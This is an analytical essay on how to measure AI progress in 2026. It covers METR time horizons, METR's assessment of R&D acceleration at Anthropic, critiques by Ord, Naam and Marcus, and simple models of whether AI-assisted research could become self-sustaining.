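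The latest horizons are too imprecise to test that prediction. In January 2026 METR increased the number of tasks that take people at least eight hours, from 14 to 31, but its 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's horizon still ran from 5 to 66 hours, as Timothy Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. If GPT-5's horizon was exactly 214 minutes, the lower end would mean that horizons had doubled about every 12 months since August 2025, and the upper end about every six weeks. A horizon at the lower end would not rule out Ge and colleagues' S-curve, although the later result for Claude Mythos Preview still counts against that curve.

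METR then added harder tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented results from the new suite on 20 November. The suite includes more open-ended work and tasks that take people far longer than the old ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article. Some capabilities continued to grow exponentially.

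AI systems did worse when the work required judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. AI systems were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This weakness is not surprising, because developers can use reinforcement learning most easily where they can check success automatically. But poor results at one point in time do not show how quickly AI systems are improving at judgement.

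Another way to measure progress is to see how much faster people work with a newer AI system. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud randomly assigned participants to Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to make the same AI training script run faster. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so they were 1.8 times as fast. This is a substantial gain, but comparing two systems on one task can't show whether the pace of progress has changed.

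### Two years of progress in one at Anthropic

The strongest claim of an acceleration in 2026 concerns a single company. METR's staff examined Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October and published the results in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They had access to internal test scores and figures on training and the compute it used, and held about 15 interviews with key staff.

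METR's main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. Since October 2025, the AECI has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If the AECI relates to time horizons as the ECI does, this speedup would cut the doubling time of time horizons almost in half. Based on all the evidence, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its AI systems about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

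Publicly released AI systems show only part of the acceleration. METR's data also include three unreleased systems that Anthropic finished training between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Anthropic's documentation for an earlier release, Haiku 5.5, had given a speed-up of only 1.7. Infobae reports that METR attributes the difference to the new systems. The blog thezvi argues that someone looking only at public systems could still see a single jump with Mythos and otherwise unchanged progress.

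A one-time jump can easily look like a faster trend. Suppose an index normally rises by 10 points a year, and one unusually large training run adds another 5 points halfway through the year. A straight line fitted to evenly spaced results from that year would rise by 17.5 points, which looks like a 1.75-fold acceleration. If the next training runs grow at the usual pace, the index will go back to rising by 10 points a year.

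Toby Ord objects to METR's result on the grounds that Mythos came from a much larger training run than its predecessors, as podcast host Luisa Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. After allowing for a one-time gain, Ord finds progress only 1.4 times as fast as before. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Both could be right if compute grew at its usual average pace but in uneven steps.

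METR repeated its analysis using other statistical methods, using other benchmarks and leaving out certain AI systems, and almost every version showed progress speeding up by a factor of about two. One odd benchmark is therefore unlikely to explain the result, but Ord's objection is about how to interpret the scores. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that the scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, just the part of the analysis that Anthropic had not redacted.

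The baseline may also exaggerate the acceleration. METR warns that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, and that the AECI concentrates on tasks with answers that are easy to check. Anthropic sped up less when compared with rivals' AI systems instead of its own past, perhaps because it was catching up. The estimate could also be too low, since some growth rates had risen further in recent months and the AECI has sometimes understated practical gains. Rodriguez gives the example of mathematics, where AI scores have not accelerated much even as AI systems solve famous open problems.

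METR attributes about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI systems, but stresses that this number is very uncertain. On that estimate, if progress is now twice as fast, it would be only about 1.2 times as fast without AI assistance. The timing fits this explanation, because the acceleration began around when Claude became able to write code for hours at a time. A hiring spree or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but would not easily explain why it lasted.

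Surveys are less helpful. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that the latest internal system made them about 12 times as productive. METR considers this very weak evidence, since people answered with little thought and a company doesn't speed up as much as its individual employees do.

Output data give a lower figure. Kwa (2026) starts from Anthropic's report that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. He calculates that, if the quality and length of the code stayed the same, coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's effective output. He presents this as his own opinion, and others at METR disagree with it. Even if he is right, the pace of progress may not have doubled, because research also needs computing power for experiments. If labour and experiments count equally, doubling researchers' output makes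 progress about 1.4 times as fast.

METR also looked for bottlenecks in algorithms, data, training compute and compute for experiments, and found none that seemed likely to stop progress over the next 12 months. It has little confidence in this finding because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as new information arrived.

Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including most of the reasoning behind the 80%. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said revealing what drives the speed-up would help competitors go faster, but conceded that the redactions make METR's work harder to verify. The public evidence therefore supports the estimate of 1.9 much better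 than it supports the explanation for it.

Anthropic uses a twofold speed-up as a warning threshold. Its August risk report put the acceleration below that level, but METR calculated from the private data that it was only just below, at 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that Anthropic's AI systems had already crossed the threshold in July. METR also said that the public version of the report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Anthropic has since stated in a stock-market filing that it has crossed the threshold. The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters for company policy, but it is tiny compared with METR's range of 1.3 to 3.

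### Real work and the success threshold

Ramez Naam thinks benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI systems can do on their own. In September 2026 he pointed to OpenAI's records of its own research tasks. Without human help, AI systems completed only 86% of the tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. He estimated their 80% time horizon at roughly 15 minutes for the first seven months of the year. The ECI implied a horizon of about four hours on METR's tasks for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI system, which is 16 times as long.

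In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) repeated the comparison in November with newer data and added Google, using the documentation for its Gemini 4 Argon. For the same AI systems, the benchmark estimate was 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. Naam also compared the internal horizons with a benchmark estimate of 26.7 hours for the best AI system on 1 September. That raised OpenAI's ratio to 133, which implies an internal horizon of about 12 minutes. The choice of AI system seems to change the ratio fourfold, but even the smaller ratio is very large.

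Naam's more important claim is that the gap is widening. A constant gap would not be evidence about growth, because two horizons can double at the same pace while one remains 33 times as long. He finds that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

Yet OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, the source of his newer OpenAI data, also reports rapid gains in success rates on longer tasks. The next table uses METR's formula to convert these rates into approximate time horizons, assuming that the two groups of tasks typically take people 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the midpoints of their ranges on a logarithmic scale.

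| OpenAI's internal research tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% | |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% | |
| Implied 50% time horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| Implied 80% time horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

By this calculation, the same data show the 50% horizon growing rapidly and the 80% horizon growing slowly. AI systems became much better at long tasks without becoming much more reliable at short ones, so their success rate now falls less steeply as tasks get longer. The 80% horizons are close to Naam's estimates, even though the calculation uses no data on short tasks.

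The slow growth of the 80% horizon is much less certain than the fast growth of the 50% horizon, because estimating the 80% horizon requires extrapolating from tasks of several hours to tasks of a few minutes. If success on the longer tasks had been 33% in October instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would have been 24 minutes and would have doubled in about seven and a half months, while the 50% horizon would barely have changed.

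The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had already objected to the 50% threshold when METR published its result for Mythos. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, he argues that the main problem with generative AI is unreliability, which a 50% threshold does not address. If doubling the length of a task halves the odds of success, an AI system with a 50% horizon of 16 hours has a 99% horizon of about 10 minutes.

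This objection is strong against the claim that a model with a 16-hour horizon can replace a person for two working days, but weaker against the growth rate, since Marcus himself says that METR's 80% chart has the same general shape. The threshold affects the growth rate only if success on short and long tasks improves at different speeds, as may have happened at OpenAI.

Marcus also compares forecasters to someone who sees a baby double its weight in four months and expects the doubling to continue. He lists several things that could stop AI progress, including energy shortages, chip shortages, and methods that work only where a computer can verify the answer. These are reasons to expect growth to level off eventually, but he doesn't say when, and he gives no measurement showing that it is already slowing.

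One reply to Naam is that the agents' success rate depends on which tasks they are given. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 35% of those that involved launching them and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished AI systems for users. For broader categories, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. If a fifth of the work moved from monitoring training runs to writing code to run finished systems, the overall success rate would fall by about 11 percentage points even if the AI systems didn't change. OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed what they delegate as the agents improved.

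Another reply, which Naam discusses in an addendum, is that some of the tasks were impossible. Suppose this explains all the failures on OpenAI's shortest tasks, and that 14% of longer tasks were impossible too. An overall success rate of 80% would then require 93% on the possible tasks. If, as before, doubling a task's length halves the odds of success, the 80% horizon on possible tasks would be 3.3 times as long as the measured one. That would explain only a small part of a 33-fold gap.

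Independent evidence also supports Naam's view of how capable AI systems are. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Kelly Hong (2026) tested six AI systems on real work from Epoch AI. None of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met Epoch's standard for employees.

### Where the findings conflict

METR's result for Anthropic is compatible with steady ECI growth across the industry if Anthropic was catching up, or if its fastest progress is in AI systems it has not released. Those explanations will become easier to test. If Anthropic had previously improved by about 14 ECI points a year, like the industry, a 1.9-fold speed-up would raise that to about 27. After a year, Anthropic would be about 13 points above the old trend, almost two-thirds of the distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5. New systems that stayed close to the old trend would support Ord's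 reading.

Ord and METR disagree more directly, because they interpret the same scores. Ord's figure of 1.4 lies outside METR's confidence interval for the AECI but inside the wider range that METR considers possible. Both his figure and METR's are consistent with progress at Anthropic not having slowed.

Naam and METR mostly measure different things. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, while OpenAI's come from the daily work of its researchers. But Naam and METR conflict if a forecaster uses METR's growth rate to predict when AI systems will do research reliably on their own. The growth of the 80% horizon on real tasks matters more for that prediction, but there is little good data on it.

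All claims of acceleration also depend on the scale used to measure capability. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no measure of AI capability has units of equal size. METR's 1.9 is too high if ten points near the top of the AECI represent less improvement than ten points lower down, and too low if they represent more.

### When AI research speeds itself up

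METR's findings attracted attention partly because they may be an early sign of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better successors, which then help even more. Rodriguez describes how the speed-up might grow, with two years of progress taking one year, then six months, then three months, then six weeks. Each period is half as long as the last, so infinitely many of them would fit into two years, which gives the hyperbola from the first section.

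Useful AI assistants don't guarantee this, because discoveries also get harder. A paper that Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham introduced for METR in July 2026 models when the feedback could sustain itself. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the first doubling of AI capability takes a year, and each doubling makes the next one require 1.5 times as much research.

| Each doubling makes research faster by a factor of | Time for the second doubling | Time for the fifth doubling | Total for five doublings |
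|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 10 months | 6 months | 3.6 years |
| 1.5 | 12 months | 12 months | 5.0 years |
| 1.2 | 15 months | 29 months | 8.2 years |
| 1.0 (no gain) | 18 months | 61 months | 13.2 years |

If research speeds up by the same factor of 1.5, the two effects cancel and growth is exponential. If it speeds up by more, growth is superexponential, and in the first row all future doublings would fit into six years. If it speeds up by less, growth slows but never reaches a ceiling.

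If METR's central estimates are right, progress became twice as fast over a year but would have been only 1.2 times as fast without AI, so AI made it about 1.7 times as fast. Time horizons doubled every four months, or three times that year, so each doubling would have made research about 20% faster.

In the example, a 20% speedup from AI is not enough for a self-sustaining loop, but it could still cause an acceleration. Suppose growing budgets for staff and computing power already make research 1.5 times as fast with each doubling. Adding the 20% from AI raises that factor to 1.8, and growth becomes superexponential. If budgets then stop growing, only the factor of 1.2 from AI remains, and growth slows. An acceleration while spending is rising, such as the one METR measured, therefore doesn't show that AI alone could sustain it.

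Naam estimates that the loop is five to ten times too weak. If that factor is measured in logarithms, each doubling in the example would make research only 4–8% faster. He published his estimate before METR's report, whose numbers imply a stronger loop. But he also notes that in Anthropic's chart of its research, Claude collaborates on or leads more than 90% of tasks and completes none autonomously. OpenAI's researchers likewise say that people came up with most of the key ideas behind its latest AI systems, according to iXBT.

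Whether the loop can sustain superexponential growth depends mainly on how quickly research gets harder. For chips, Bloom and colleagues' figures imply that each doubling of density required only about 15% more researchers than the last. If AI research were similar, a 20% gain would be enough. The estimate that Whitfill and colleagues quote for AI algorithms is much less favourable. It implies that compute for experiments must grow about 2.1-fold with each doubling of efficiency to keep the pace constant. If a 20% faster pace is equivalent to 20% more compute for experiments, AI now provides about a quarter of what the loop would need. This estimate is rough because it treats a doubling of the time horizon and a doubling of algorithmic efficiency as the same step, but it is close to Naam's range.
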